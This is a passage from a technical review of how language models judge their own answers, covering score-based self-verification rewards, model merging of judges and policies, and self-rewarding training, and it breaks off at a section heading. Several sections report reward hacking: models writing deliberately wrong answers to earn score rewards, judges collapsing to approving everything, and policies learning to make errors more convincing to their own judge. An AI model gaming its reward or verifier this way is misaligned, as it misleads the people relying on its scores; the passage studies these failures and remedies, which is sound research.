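In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about images and then write a score from 0 to 1 in the same output. This saves a second prompt but caused two failures.

The first failure came from giving the same reward for any score on the right side of a threshold. Most answers were correct, so high scores usually earned the reward, and within 17 training steps the model gave nearly every answer a score of 1. Once all the scores were the same, there were no differences for GRPO to use, and the model stopped learning to judge.

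Their solution was to reward the order of the scores. For each answer i, let C_i be the answers in the group with the opposite mark. The reward is the share of them that the model ranks correctly against answer i:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j \in C_i} \mathbb{1}\big[(s_i - s_j)(c_i - c_j) > 0\big]$$

where s is the model's score and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose six answers are correct and the two wrong ones have scores of 0.4 and 0.8. A correct answer with a score of 0.7 ranks above one of the wrong answers but below the other, so it earns 0.5. If every score is 1, nothing earns a reward. The drawback is that only the order counts. The scores may not work as probabilities, so a system that has to accept or reject answers needs to calibrate them afterwards.

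The second failure came from adding the reward for the answer to the reward for the score. The model learned to write obviously wrong answers and give them low scores, which could earn more than an honest attempt at a hard problem. If an honest attempt has a 30% chance of being right and its score earns 0.6 on average, the expected total is 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with a score near zero earns nothing for the answer, but its score can earn a full point if another answer in the group is correct.

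Xiong's policy learned to make mistakes and then correct them for a similar reason, when correcting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than getting it right the first time. Qiu and colleagues prevented this by calculating one advantage from the answer's reward, which they applied only to the answer's tokens, and another from the score's reward, which they applied only to the score's tokens. Zhang's method avoids the problem without this step because the solution being judged is part of the prompt, so the reward for the verdict never affects the solution's tokens.

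Qiu and colleagues also ran a crossed comparison. Each policy wrote eight answers to every question in MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, and each judge picked one. These are the accuracies of the chosen answers:

| Policy | Untrained judge | Judge trained only to answer | Judge trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.0 | 56.4 | 56.5 |
| Trained only to answer | 60.7 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
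| Trained on both tasks | 62.3 | 62.3 | 65.0 |

The model trained on both tasks was the best judge of its own answers by 2.7 points, but it was no better than the other judges on other models' answers. The same pattern appeared with four and twelve samples. If models were inherently bad at judging themselves, we would expect the opposite. Training on current answers may have made the judge better at assessing its own policy in particular, or the judge may have done better with answers in the format it had trained on. On phone-control tasks, the same kind of judge was best for all three policies, so its advantage isn't always limited to its own answers.

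### Correcting only the scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separates the tasks in another way. The model answers open-ended requests and predicts the five scores, each from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 will give the response for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A short phase of reinforcement learning improves both the responses and the predictions. The second phase takes the responses the model has just written, replaces its predicted scores with GPT-5.4's actual ones, and trains the model on only those score tokens. The two phases then repeat.

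After 15 cycles on 160 prompts, agreement with GPT-5.4 on one dataset rose from 0.632 to 0.731, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.675 with about 5,000 prompts. When the second phase trained on the whole response instead of only the scores, response quality fell on all four benchmarks. Restricting the loss to the scores can still change the answers, because both depend on the same weights. The failed version of LaSeR's loss also applied to a single token, and it still damaged problem-solving.

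The result suggests that a small number of fresh labels can improve a self-judge substantially, but it doesn't show that this would work for correctness, because the target was another model's opinion. Each result also comes from only one training run. The paper compares the untrained model's predictions with random guessing, which is a weak baseline. GPT-5.4's scores cluster in the middle of the range, so always predicting its typical scores would also beat random guessing.

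### Choosing a method and spotting failure

Last-token scoring is a sensible first choice for a team already running reinforcement learning with an answer key. It adds almost no computation, and its scores were well calibrated in maths, with an average calibration error of 0.09. Written checks are slower, but they are better when the policy needs a description of what went wrong to revise an answer. These papers don't compare the two methods on the same policy, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

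If the judge will only rank samples, Qiu's ordering reward suits the task and doesn't reward giving every answer the same score. If the main goal is to improve the policy's own answers, alternating between solving and judging has the best results so far. If the policy has finished training, it may be enough to label a few hundred of its latest answers and train only the scores. A separate adapter for judging would keep this training from changing the policy's answers.

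Average verdict accuracy can look healthy while any of these methods is failing, so it helps to watch other measurements during training:

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every score is near 1, and TNR falls | The judge is exploiting the high share of correct answers | Balance the examples or reward the order of scores |
| Verdicts improve while first attempts get worse | The policy is writing mistakes that are easy to judge, or judging is interfering with solving | Give answers and verdicts separate rewards, and reduce the weight on judging |
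| Pooled AUROC is high but AUROC within problems is near 0.5 | The judge recognises hard problems, not wrong answers | Train on correct and wrong answers to the same problem |
| Scores closely follow answer length | The judge relies on length | Compare answers of similar length |
| Verdicts are good on old answers but poor on new ones | The buffer is out of date | Shorten the buffer or judge more often |

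The second warning sign is easiest to interpret by comparison with a run trained only to solve problems. If first attempts are worse than in that run, reading a sample of the wrong answers should show whether the policy has learned to make obvious mistakes. For the final test of selection, the judge's weighted vote and a plain majority vote should use the same samples, and the weighting coefficient should be chosen on other problems. Otherwise, a one-point gain like the one on MATH500 could come from the samples or the tuning instead of the judge.

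## Merging the weights of judges and policies

Training a self-judge on the policy's current answers requires new labels and more computation. Model merging instead averages the weights of existing models into one model of the same size, with no further training. Xiong and colleagues briefly suggested in their conclusion that it might address both distribution shift and limited capacity. They cited two earlier studies but didn't test it.

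### How averaging weights works

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two models with the same architecture. The merged model is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

where λ, the mixing weight, lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, every weight in the merged model is halfway between its values in the two parents.

If both models were fine-tuned from the same starting model θ_0, we can also describe the merge by what each round of training changed. The difference τ_A = θ_A − θ_0 is called a *task vector*, and the merged model is

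$$\theta = \theta_0 + a\,\tau_A + b\,\tau_B$$

This equals the plain average when a = 1 − λ and b = λ. But a and b don't have to sum to one, so the merge can also add both changes in full.

A network with only two weights shows why merging can work and how it can fail. Its weights are u and v, and for an input x it outputs u·v·x. The starting model has weights (2, 3) and outputs 6x. Training on one task moves the weights to (2.2, 3), which outputs 6.6x, and training on another moves them to (2, 3.2), which outputs 6.4x. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (2.1, 3.1), which outputs 6.51x, almost the same as the 6.5x from running both models and averaging their outputs. Adding both task vectors in full to the starting weights gives (2.2, 3.2), which outputs 7.04x.

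Suppose the first model had started from different weights and ended at (−2.2, −3). The minus signs cancel, so it still outputs 6.6x. But averaging it with the second model gives (−0.1, 0.1), which outputs −0.01x. Large networks have many more such symmetries, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model keeps the weights aligned. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that averaging fails for models trained from scratch, even if they began with the same random weights.

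Two models that start from the same weights can still learn conflicting changes. If one task raises u by 0.2 and the other lowers it by 0.2, averaging returns u to 2 and the merged model loses both changes.

The last layers of a policy and an ORM usually can't be averaged, because they have different shapes. A policy's decoding layer turns the network's internal representation into probabilities for the next token, while an ORM usually has a score layer that turns the representation into one number. A merged model could keep both layers on top of the averaged network, but each would then receive a slightly different representation from the one it was trained on. It is simpler to train the judge to answer "Yes" or "No", because it then has the same layers as the policy.

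Score layers need a common starting point for the same reason the rest of the network does. Ramé and colleagues therefore first train a score layer with the rest of the network frozen, then use it as the starting score layer in every reward model.

### The two studies behind the proposal

Ramé and colleagues merged reward models with one another by averaging the weights of several small PaLM reward models. They trained these models on the same comparisons of summaries but varied the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3 and the test summaries from PaLM policies, so there was a real distribution shift. A larger PaLM model supplied the preference labels.

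Merging two reward models produced a model that ranked the unfamiliar summaries at least as accurately as the original two did on average, and about as accurately as an ensemble that ran both. The improvement was small. The original and merged models all scored around 76%, within about a percentage point of one another.

Averaging also made the reward models less sensitive to wrong labels. When the team swapped 25% of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble did, and it was slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries. Their explanation also holds in the two-weight network. Suppose u detects a cue in a summary and v uses it in the score. A training run that learns the cue ends at (1, 1), and a run that misses it ends at (0, 0). If a share p of the runs learn the cue, an ensemble gives it a strength of p, but the averaged weights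 are (p, p) and give it a strength of p². With averaged weights, a useful cue that 90% of runs learn has a strength of 0.81, and an accidental cue that 30% of runs learn has a strength of 0.09. The useful cue is therefore 9 times as strong as the accidental one, compared with 3 times in the ensemble.

With L layers, the same reasoning gives pᴸ. In a 32-layer network, even the cue that 90% of runs learn would keep only about 3% of its strength, so the argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

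In the paper's best-known result, a policy trained against the merged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the larger PaLM model. This effect is much larger than the one-point accuracy gain, but the policy's reward in that experiment was the reward model's score, so the policy could exploit any small flaw in it. Xiong's team instead rewarded correct final answers, so the accuracy gain is a better guide to how much averaging several judges would reduce their 10.3-point drop. Protection against wrong labels may also matter less in their case, because their labels came from an answer key and should be mostly right, except for solutions that reached the right number by luck.

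Averaging weights also loses some information that an ensemble provides. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, run three reward models and treat the largest difference between their scores as a sign that the scores are unreliable. If three judges score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their disagreement is a reason to have a person check it. A merged judge would return a single score, which wouldn't show that disagreement.

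The other study that Xiong's team cited, *Speciality vs Generality* (2023), deals with *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses older abilities as it learns a new task. A simple average of the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning gave a better balance between the new skill and the old abilities than other ways to limit forgetting.

In Xiong's main experiment, first-attempt accuracy rose slightly, so there was little forgetting to repair, at least in maths. Averaging the new policy's weights with the original's could still help, because the judge learned from the original policy's answers, and the merged policy's answers should resemble those more closely than the new policy's do.

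One study merged judges with other judges, and the other merged a policy with an earlier version of itself, so neither merged a policy with its own judge.

### Merging a judge with a maths model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, came closer by merging a reward model with a model that solves problems. Their reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on general chat preferences. They merged it with MetaMath or MAmmoTH, two maths models fine-tuned from the same Llama 2, giving the maths model a weight of 0.35. They kept the reward model's score layer and discarded the maths model's decoding layer, so the merged model could score answers but not generate text. They also repeated the experiment with Mistral models.

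The table gives accuracy at choosing the better of two responses on RewardBench, followed by accuracy on GSM8K when the reward model picks one of 16 answers written by a Llama 2 chat model.

| Reward model | RewardBench maths | RewardBench code | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama 2 + MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 + MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 40.5 |
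| Mistral | 55.0 | 93.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral + MAmmoTH2-Plus | 85.0 | 92.6 | 46.6 |

Best-of-16 selection is closer to how a judge would be used, and the gains in that column are much smaller. The Mistral merge gained 30 points on RewardBench maths but only 2.4 on GSM8K. The Llama 2 merges with maths models also lost about 3 points on RewardBench's deliberately tricky chat comparisons.

Lin and colleagues tried mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommend giving the domain model a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. Performance fell when the maths model's share was large, probably because the score layer then takes its input from a network that was never trained to judge. Choosing the weight requires a small labelled set, so the team also tried fine-tuning the reward model on such a set. This raised accuracy on the training examples but not on the other benchmarks.

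This is good evidence that a solver's weights can improve a 7-billion-parameter judge without making it larger. But the unmerged reward model had learned from general chat preferences, so the maths models had a lot to add. Xiong's self-judge already shares its weights with a policy trained on maths, so merging the two would add much less.

### Merging a policy with its own checkpoints

Two studies from 2025 merge different versions of one policy. Both are relevant to whether merging can keep a policy from drifting while it trains on its own output, but neither measures verdicts.

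Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, fine-tuned models on their own correct solutions. The models improved on the kind of problem they had trained on but got worse at other reasoning tasks. The researchers argue that this happened because training mostly changed the middle layers, which matter least for maths, so the model was memorising more than it was learning to reason. They base this on a comparison with a maths model trained on 700 billion tokens of real data, whose early and late layers changed most. The two models differ in many other ways, so the explanation is tentative.

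Their remedy, Iterative Model Merging, pulls the model back towards the original after every round:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\big(\theta_{\text{current}} + \hat\delta\big)$$

Here δ̂ is the change in the weights from the latest round of training, after a step called DARE. DARE randomly deletes most of the individual changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 80% of them, a surviving change of 0.01 becomes 0.05. Yuan and colleagues report improvements on both the training subjects and other reasoning tasks.

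A self-judge that trains repeatedly on its policy's answers could use the same formula. The policy would then change more slowly, so judging examples from earlier rounds would stay relevant for longer, but the model would also lose some of what it had just learned about judging.

In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) merged checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that looked at playing cards and had to build a formula equal to 24. The merged model, an average of all earlier checkpoints, did better than the latest checkpoint and varied less from one update to the next. They then used the merged model as a teacher, rewarding the policy for reasoning similarly. The trained policy succeeded in 53.5% of games, compared with 44.5% for an earlier method with GPT-4o as the teacher.

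They used TIES, a merging method designed to reduce the conflicts that arise in plain averaging. It discards small weight changes, determines whether the increases or decreases to each weight have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three checkpoints change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the increases have the larger total, so TIES averages the first two and gets +0.4, whereas a plain average would give +0.2.

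A merged model that plays better than the latest checkpoint might also judge its answers better, but Wei and colleagues used it only to guide the policy's reasoning. Some evidence also favors merging models from separate runs over relying on a single run. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints from one reward model's training brought smaller gains than averaging separate runs, because late checkpoints were too alike and early ones were less accurate.

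### Merging compared with joint training

The closest evidence on self-judging comes from Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a broad set of examples, then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from it, one each for maths, coding, science, following instructions and using tools. They merged the specialists and compared the result with a single model trained on all five subjects.

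The two approaches produced about equally good policies, with average scores of 73.05 for the merged model and 72.89 for the jointly trained one on the four benchmarks they also used for judging. They then had each model judge its own answers, either from the final answer alone or with the full reasoning:

| Benchmark | Model | Own answers correct | Judging, answer only | Judging, full reasoning |
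|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Merged | 81.2 | 82.9 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Joint | 81.2 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | Merged | 92.6 | 91.0 | 79.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | Joint | 93.5 | 80.5 | 27.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | Merged | 60.8 | 88.4 | 95.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | Joint | 63.2 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Merged | 57.6 | 59.9 | 61.1 |
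| GPQA Diamond (science) | Joint | 53.6 | 55.9 | 42.6 |

On average, the merged model scored 80.6 from answers alone and 82.3 with the reasoning, compared with 73.9 and 58.1 for the jointly trained model. Wang and colleagues suggest that training signals from different subjects interfered with each other during joint training, and that merging reduced the harm.

The paper doesn't report the true positive rate (TPR) or true negative rate (TNR), and some of these scores look less impressive next to the share of answers that are correct. If they are plain accuracies, a judge that accepted every answer would score 92.6 on the merged model's IFEval answers, higher than either of the merged model's own scores. On AIME, the merged model's 82.9 from answers alone is less than two points above what accepting every answer would score. Its 93.3 with full reasoning is much better, and implies that it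 rejects at least 64% of its wrong answers. The corresponding minimum for the jointly trained model is 27%.

The joint model scored only 27.5 on IFEval, which ordinary leniency can't explain either. Because 93.5% of the answers were correct, the model must have accepted fewer than 30% of the correct ones or failed to give readable verdicts. Either failure would be serious in use, but a new threshold or output format might fix much of it.

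Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 83.3 when judging its own answers with full reasoning, which may be the most useful comparison. None of the specialists had been trained as a judge, so merging mostly preserved an ability the model already had, while joint training lost a large part of it. This supports merging as a way to keep a model from forgetting how to judge, but it doesn't show that merging a policy with a trained judge would make the verdicts more accurate.

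The joint model also trained for 1,000 steps, compared with 400 for each specialist, so the longer training may explain part of its decline. A model distilled from all five specialists on the same mixed data still scored 81.0, so mixing subjects doesn't necessarily ruin a model's judging.

A plain average of the five specialists scored 53.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for TIES. The starting model's scores average about 48, so plain averaging produced less than half of the improvement that TIES did, as one would expect when each specialist's task vector shrinks to a fifth of its size. Merging also lowered some specialists' scores. The coding model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 65.0 to 60.4 when it was merged with the maths model, but rose to 66.5 when it was merged with the tool-use model.

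Merging saves computation only if the separate models already exist. Training the five specialists took about 15,800 GPU hours, while the joint run took about 10,100.

### Whether merging can help with limited capacity

A merged model has the same number of weights as each of its parents, so joint training could in principle have reached the same weights. Let L(θ) be a model's combined error at solving and judging on some fixed set of problems, with task vectors τ_P for solving and τ_J for judging. Then

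$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \;\le\; L(\theta_0 + a\,\tau_P + b\,\tau_J)$$

No merge can outperform the best possible model of the same size. If merging closed the 1.7-point gap that Xiong and colleagues attributed to capacity, it would show that capacity was not the limit, because joint training had failed to find better weights that exist at that size. Overcoming a capacity limit requires more parameters, either in a larger model or in a separate adapter for judging.

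The case for merging is stronger for distribution shift, but it depends on which models are merged. Combining a solver with a judge creates a new policy whose answers may differ from any the judge has seen, which could make the shift worse. Averaging the self-judging model with the original policy should reduce the shift, because it moves the answers back towards the judge's training data.

Averaging the self-judge's weights with those of the original policy reduces the shift in its answers, but it also weakens its judging, because the original policy was never trained to judge. Before merging, Xiong's self-judge rejects 86.7% of the original policy's wrong answers but only 76.4% of its own. Merging helps only if the answers return to the original policy's style faster than the model loses its judging skill.

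Suppose a merge with 75% of its weight on the self-judging model rejects 82% of its own wrong answers and 84% of the original policy's, at the same TPRs as before. The gap between the two rejection rates has shrunk from 10.3 points to 2, while the rate on the original policy's answers, which are familiar to the judge, has fallen by 2.7 points. That would be a good tradeoff. If the merge instead rejects 77% and 79%, the gap is also 2 points, but almost entirely because the judge has become worse on familiar answers.

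### A protocol for testing it

None of the studies above merges a policy with its own trained judge and measures the verdicts on the merged model's answers. Testing this on Xiong's setup would need only a few training runs.

1. Start from one policy and train three models from it. The solver learns solutions and revisions, the judge learns "Yes" or "No" verdicts, and the joint model learns everything. Each should see the same examples for its task, the same number of times. Train at least three copies of the joint model with different random seeds.

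2. Build the merges in the table below. For averages of two models, try mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the solver and judge, try 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each task vector, which gives 16 combinations.

3. Choose the mixing weights on validation problems. Have each chosen model answer the test problems itself and then judge its answers. Record TPR, TNR, the probability of "Yes" and first-attempt accuracy.

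4. Have the same merged model judge a fixed set of the original policy's answers, and have the unmerged judge score the merged model's answers.

| Merge | Explanation it tests | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Several joint models averaged together | Accidents of individual training runs make the verdicts less reliable | One joint model, and an ensemble of all of them |
| Joint model averaged with the original policy | Fine-tuning moved the answers away from the judge's training data | A joint model trained for fewer steps |
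| Solver's and judge's task vectors added together | Solving and judging interfered during training | The joint model |

The shorter training run is an important control because, like averaging, it keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If it does as well as the averaged model, merging has no particular advantage.

The judges should be compared at matched TPR or by AUROC, as in the crossed comparison, because shrinking the judge's task vector moves its probability of "Yes" back towards the untrained model's, which can change the threshold considerably.

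When many merges are tested, the best one can also score well by chance. On the MATH test set, with about 3,150 wrong answers per model, a TNR near 78% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If 16 merges were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still look about 1.3 points better than average. Chance could therefore explain most of the 1.7-point gap, so the mixing weights need to be chosen on separate validation problems. The measured difference between two models on the test set would be uncertain by about 2 points either way, so detecting a 1.7-point recovery would also require several answers per problem and repeated training runs. A recovery of most of the 10.3-point drop would be easy to detect.

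If a model made by adding the two task vectors judges both its own answers and the original policy's more accurately than a jointly trained model does, joint training was probably interfering with judging. If a merged model improves only on its own answers, either the distribution shift is smaller or its mistakes are easier to spot. Testing the unmerged judge on the same answers helps to distinguish these two explanations, especially alongside an outside judge trained on neither policy's answers. If no merge helps but a larger model trained on the same data does better, the limit is more likely to be model capacity.

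A merged model that beats the joint model should next be compared with a joint model trained on fresh answers. *LaSeR* found that a self-judge trained this way was about as accurate as an external ORM of the same size. A merged model would have to match that accuracy, or come close enough to be useful to a team that has the old checkpoints but can't label new answers.

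## Using the model's own verdicts as its training reward

Developers can use a model's verdicts on its own answers as the training reward even without an answer key, as Yuan and colleagues did in the original self-rewarding experiments. But without a key to correct the model's judgments during training, the reward can rise while the answers stay the same or get worse.

### Where leniency enters the reward

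Let π_θ be a policy with weights θ, and let V_φ(x, y) be the probability that a judge with weights φ accepts answer y to question x. The average reward is

$$J(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[V_\phi(x, y)\big]$$

A frozen external judge keeps the same φ throughout, so this number can change only if the policy's answers do. For a self-judge, φ and θ are the same weights, and the gradient has two terms:

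$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{the answers change}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta V_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{the judge changes}}$$

The first term makes accepted answers more probable. The second makes the judge more willing to accept whatever the policy already writes.

Reinforcement learning code usually treats the reward as a plain number, which drops the second term. The judge still changes, because every update to the policy is also an update to the judge. If g is the first term and η is a small step size, one update changes the reward by about

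$$\eta\,\lVert g \rVert^2 + \eta\,\big\langle g,\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta V_\theta(x,y)] \big\rangle$$

The last part is a side effect of training the policy. It can make the judge more lenient or more strict, and nothing in the reward counteracts a shift toward leniency.

A small increase in the judge's leniency can raise the reward more than a larger gain in the policy's accuracy. Suppose the policy's accuracy b is 20%, the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is 95% and its true negative rate (TNR) is 35%. The judge then accepts, and so rewards, a share p = b·TPR + (1 − b)(1 − TNR) of the answers, or 71%. Raising the policy's accuracy to 30% would raise acceptance to 74%, while lowering the TNR to 30% instead would raise it to 75%.

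TNR can also fall when the judge's weights never change, if the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge overrates. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, call this *exploiting* the judge and call a change in the judge itself *rewriting*. They separated the two in a model that generates images and also judges how well they match a prompt. The judge used the weights that training was updating in one set of runs and a frozen copy in the other. Neither set included the second term of the gradient.

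Over five seeds, scores on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the judge that shared weights with the model being trained. When both judges scored a fixed set of good and bad images, the frozen judge's AUROC stayed at 0.812 and the shared judge's fell to 0.630. Sharing weights damaged the judge, but most of the drop in GenEval scores also occurred with the frozen judge. The proportions may differ for text.

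### Soft-SVeRL

In *Soft-SVeRL*, a team at Cohere observed a similar collapse in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using a certain word. A checklist turned each requirement into a yes-or-no question, and the model's reward depended on how many requirements it judged its own response to meet. The team measured real progress with IFEval, which checks such requirements with fixed rules instead of a judge.

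Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while its reward rose. The team calls this "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly every item. Both trends fit that explanation, but they could also occur if the model had learned to write failing answers that convince the judge.

Their remedy adds two terms to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

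The first term is the checklist reward. The second rewards correct verdicts on labelled examples. Some of these examples have trusted labels, and others are the model's recent responses, labelled by the judge's repeated votes. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes", and a negative one if at most 37.5% are. The third term penalises "Yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item.

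These are the IFEval scores after 100 steps:

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Trusted labels, 3 votes per item, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Recent responses added | 76.27 |
| 8 votes per item | 77.02 |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points, which makes the contribution of each change uncertain. The comparison with the collapsed run is also uneven, because that run's 55.1% is its score after 400 steps.

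The penalty applies only to responses that the judge has marked as failing at least one item, so a judge that approves everything never incurs it. Only the trusted labels could correct such a judge, though the penalty can slow a drift towards leniency.

The team also used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. After 200 steps, the policy scored 73.83%, so it neither collapsed nor improved. This suggests that the trusted labels, which the frozen copy didn't learn from, produced much of the three-point gain. Frozen external judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters raised the score to 82.4% and 84.0% in as many steps. Those judges were much more capable as well as separate, and the frozen copy's result suggests that the improvement came from their capability.

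### Errors that convince other judges

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts about grade-school maths. Each model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without a reference answer. Direct preference optimisation then made the accepted answers more probable than the rejected ones. Throughout, Zhou checked answers against a key that neither the judge nor the training process could use.

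With Gemma-3-12B, two rounds of this produced different results depending on the random seed. In a separate set of runs, the reward came from a verifier that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training, measured on 256 test questions:

| Seed | Accepted by self-judge | Correct | Accepted by solving verifier | Correct |
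|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2 → 81.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 24.6 → 21.1 | 24.2 → 21.1 |
| 1 | 65.6 → 86.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 24.6 → 25.8 | 24.2 → 25.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 → 59.8 | 24.2 → 23.0 | 24.6 → 23.1 | 24.2 → 23.1 |
| 3 | 65.2 → 81.6 | 24.2 → 25.4 | not run | not run |
| 4 | 65.2 → 64.1 | 24.2 → 24.2 | not run | not run |

In three of the five self-judged runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no detectable change in accuracy. The true negative rate (TNR) in those runs fell from 46% to between 18% and 25%. The other two runs showed no such inflation, so one run without inflation is weak evidence that a self-reward is safe.

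Zhou found a larger effect with Qwen3-4B. Averaged over three seeds, acceptance rose from 71.6% to 93.8% while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. This was mostly because the policy learned to make its errors more convincing, not because the judge's weights changed. The original, untrained judge rejected 11% of the new wrong answers, compared with 35% of the old ones. Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, rejected 43% of the new errors and 52% of the old ones.

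These policies had to answer in a short format without extended reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. This matters because the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

$$p - b = (1-b)(1-\text{TNR}) - b\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-b$$

The gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, so it can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time but only 16 points for one that is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason, it was about 84% accurate, and its gap after training was only 8.6 points. Accuracy can also be low without an artificial format. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned normally about programming problems solved 30% of them, and its gap was 27.5 points before any training on its verdicts.

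The solving verifier stayed close to the truth because it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its TNR is therefore at least its accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. With the Gemma policy, the verifier was Qwen3-4B, which solved about 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so it was close to an answer key. It could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

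A true self-judge has less to gain from solving first, since it may repeat the mistake it is judging. Zhou found the expected pattern when judges picked from 16 programming solutions. Solving first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 58.8 to 63.7. Even the accurate verifier didn't make the Gemma policy detectably better at maths in two rounds, though it did keep the reward from becoming misleading.

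### Why confident mistakes do the most damage

A model doesn't need to write verdicts to reward itself. It can answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper published at ICML 2026, used mostly this kind of reward to study how a model reinforces its own errors. They measure noise as the average distance between the reward r_i and the reward r_i* that an answer key would give:

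$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^{*}|$$

Suppose eight attempts at the O'Hara problem include three answers of 17, two of the correct 11 and three other wrong answers, all different. The vote rewards 17, so five of the eight rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.625. If the model were more confident and gave 17 six times and 11 twice, all eight rewards would be wrong. Training then makes 17 even more common, which strengthens the next vote for it.

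Two further measures describe the pattern of errors. The first is how closely the reward follows the policy's own confidence. The second compares rewards wrongly given to incorrect answers with rewards wrongly withheld from correct ones. As training continued, the noise in the reward grew, and more of it came from rewarding incorrect answers.

To find out which errors matter more, Tan and colleagues used the answer key to correct some of the rewards in an arithmetic task. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Correcting 30% of the rewards given to wrong answers raised accuracy to 75.4%, about the same as the 74.8% reached by correcting every reward withheld from a right answer. Correcting all the rewards given to wrong answers raised it to 96.0%. This difference may partly reflect how many errors of each kind there were, but over-rewarding was also more harmful in a separate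 experiment that held total noise constant. When verdicts serve as the reward, a low TNR (accepting many wrong answers) is therefore more harmful than a low TPR (rejecting many right ones), which favours a strict threshold.

They also trained models on verdicts from an LLM judge, as one of several self-rewarding methods. These are the average test scores:

| Model and subject | Before | Verdicts | Majority vote | Answer key |
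|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition maths | 25.7 | 13.4 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition maths | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 48.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.4 |

Training models on their own verdicts helped in three of the five settings, but it did worse than a majority vote in all five. On competition maths, it left both models worse than they were before training.

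Tan and colleagues' remedy is to train two copies of the policy on different questions and pool their answers for the vote. They give the winning answer less weight when agreement is weak, then merge the copies with TIES. The Qwen model scored 37.5 on competition maths, compared with 35.3 for the best single-policy method. The two copies diverge during training, but they start from the same weights, so they can still share mistakes.

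### Whether a frozen external judge is safer

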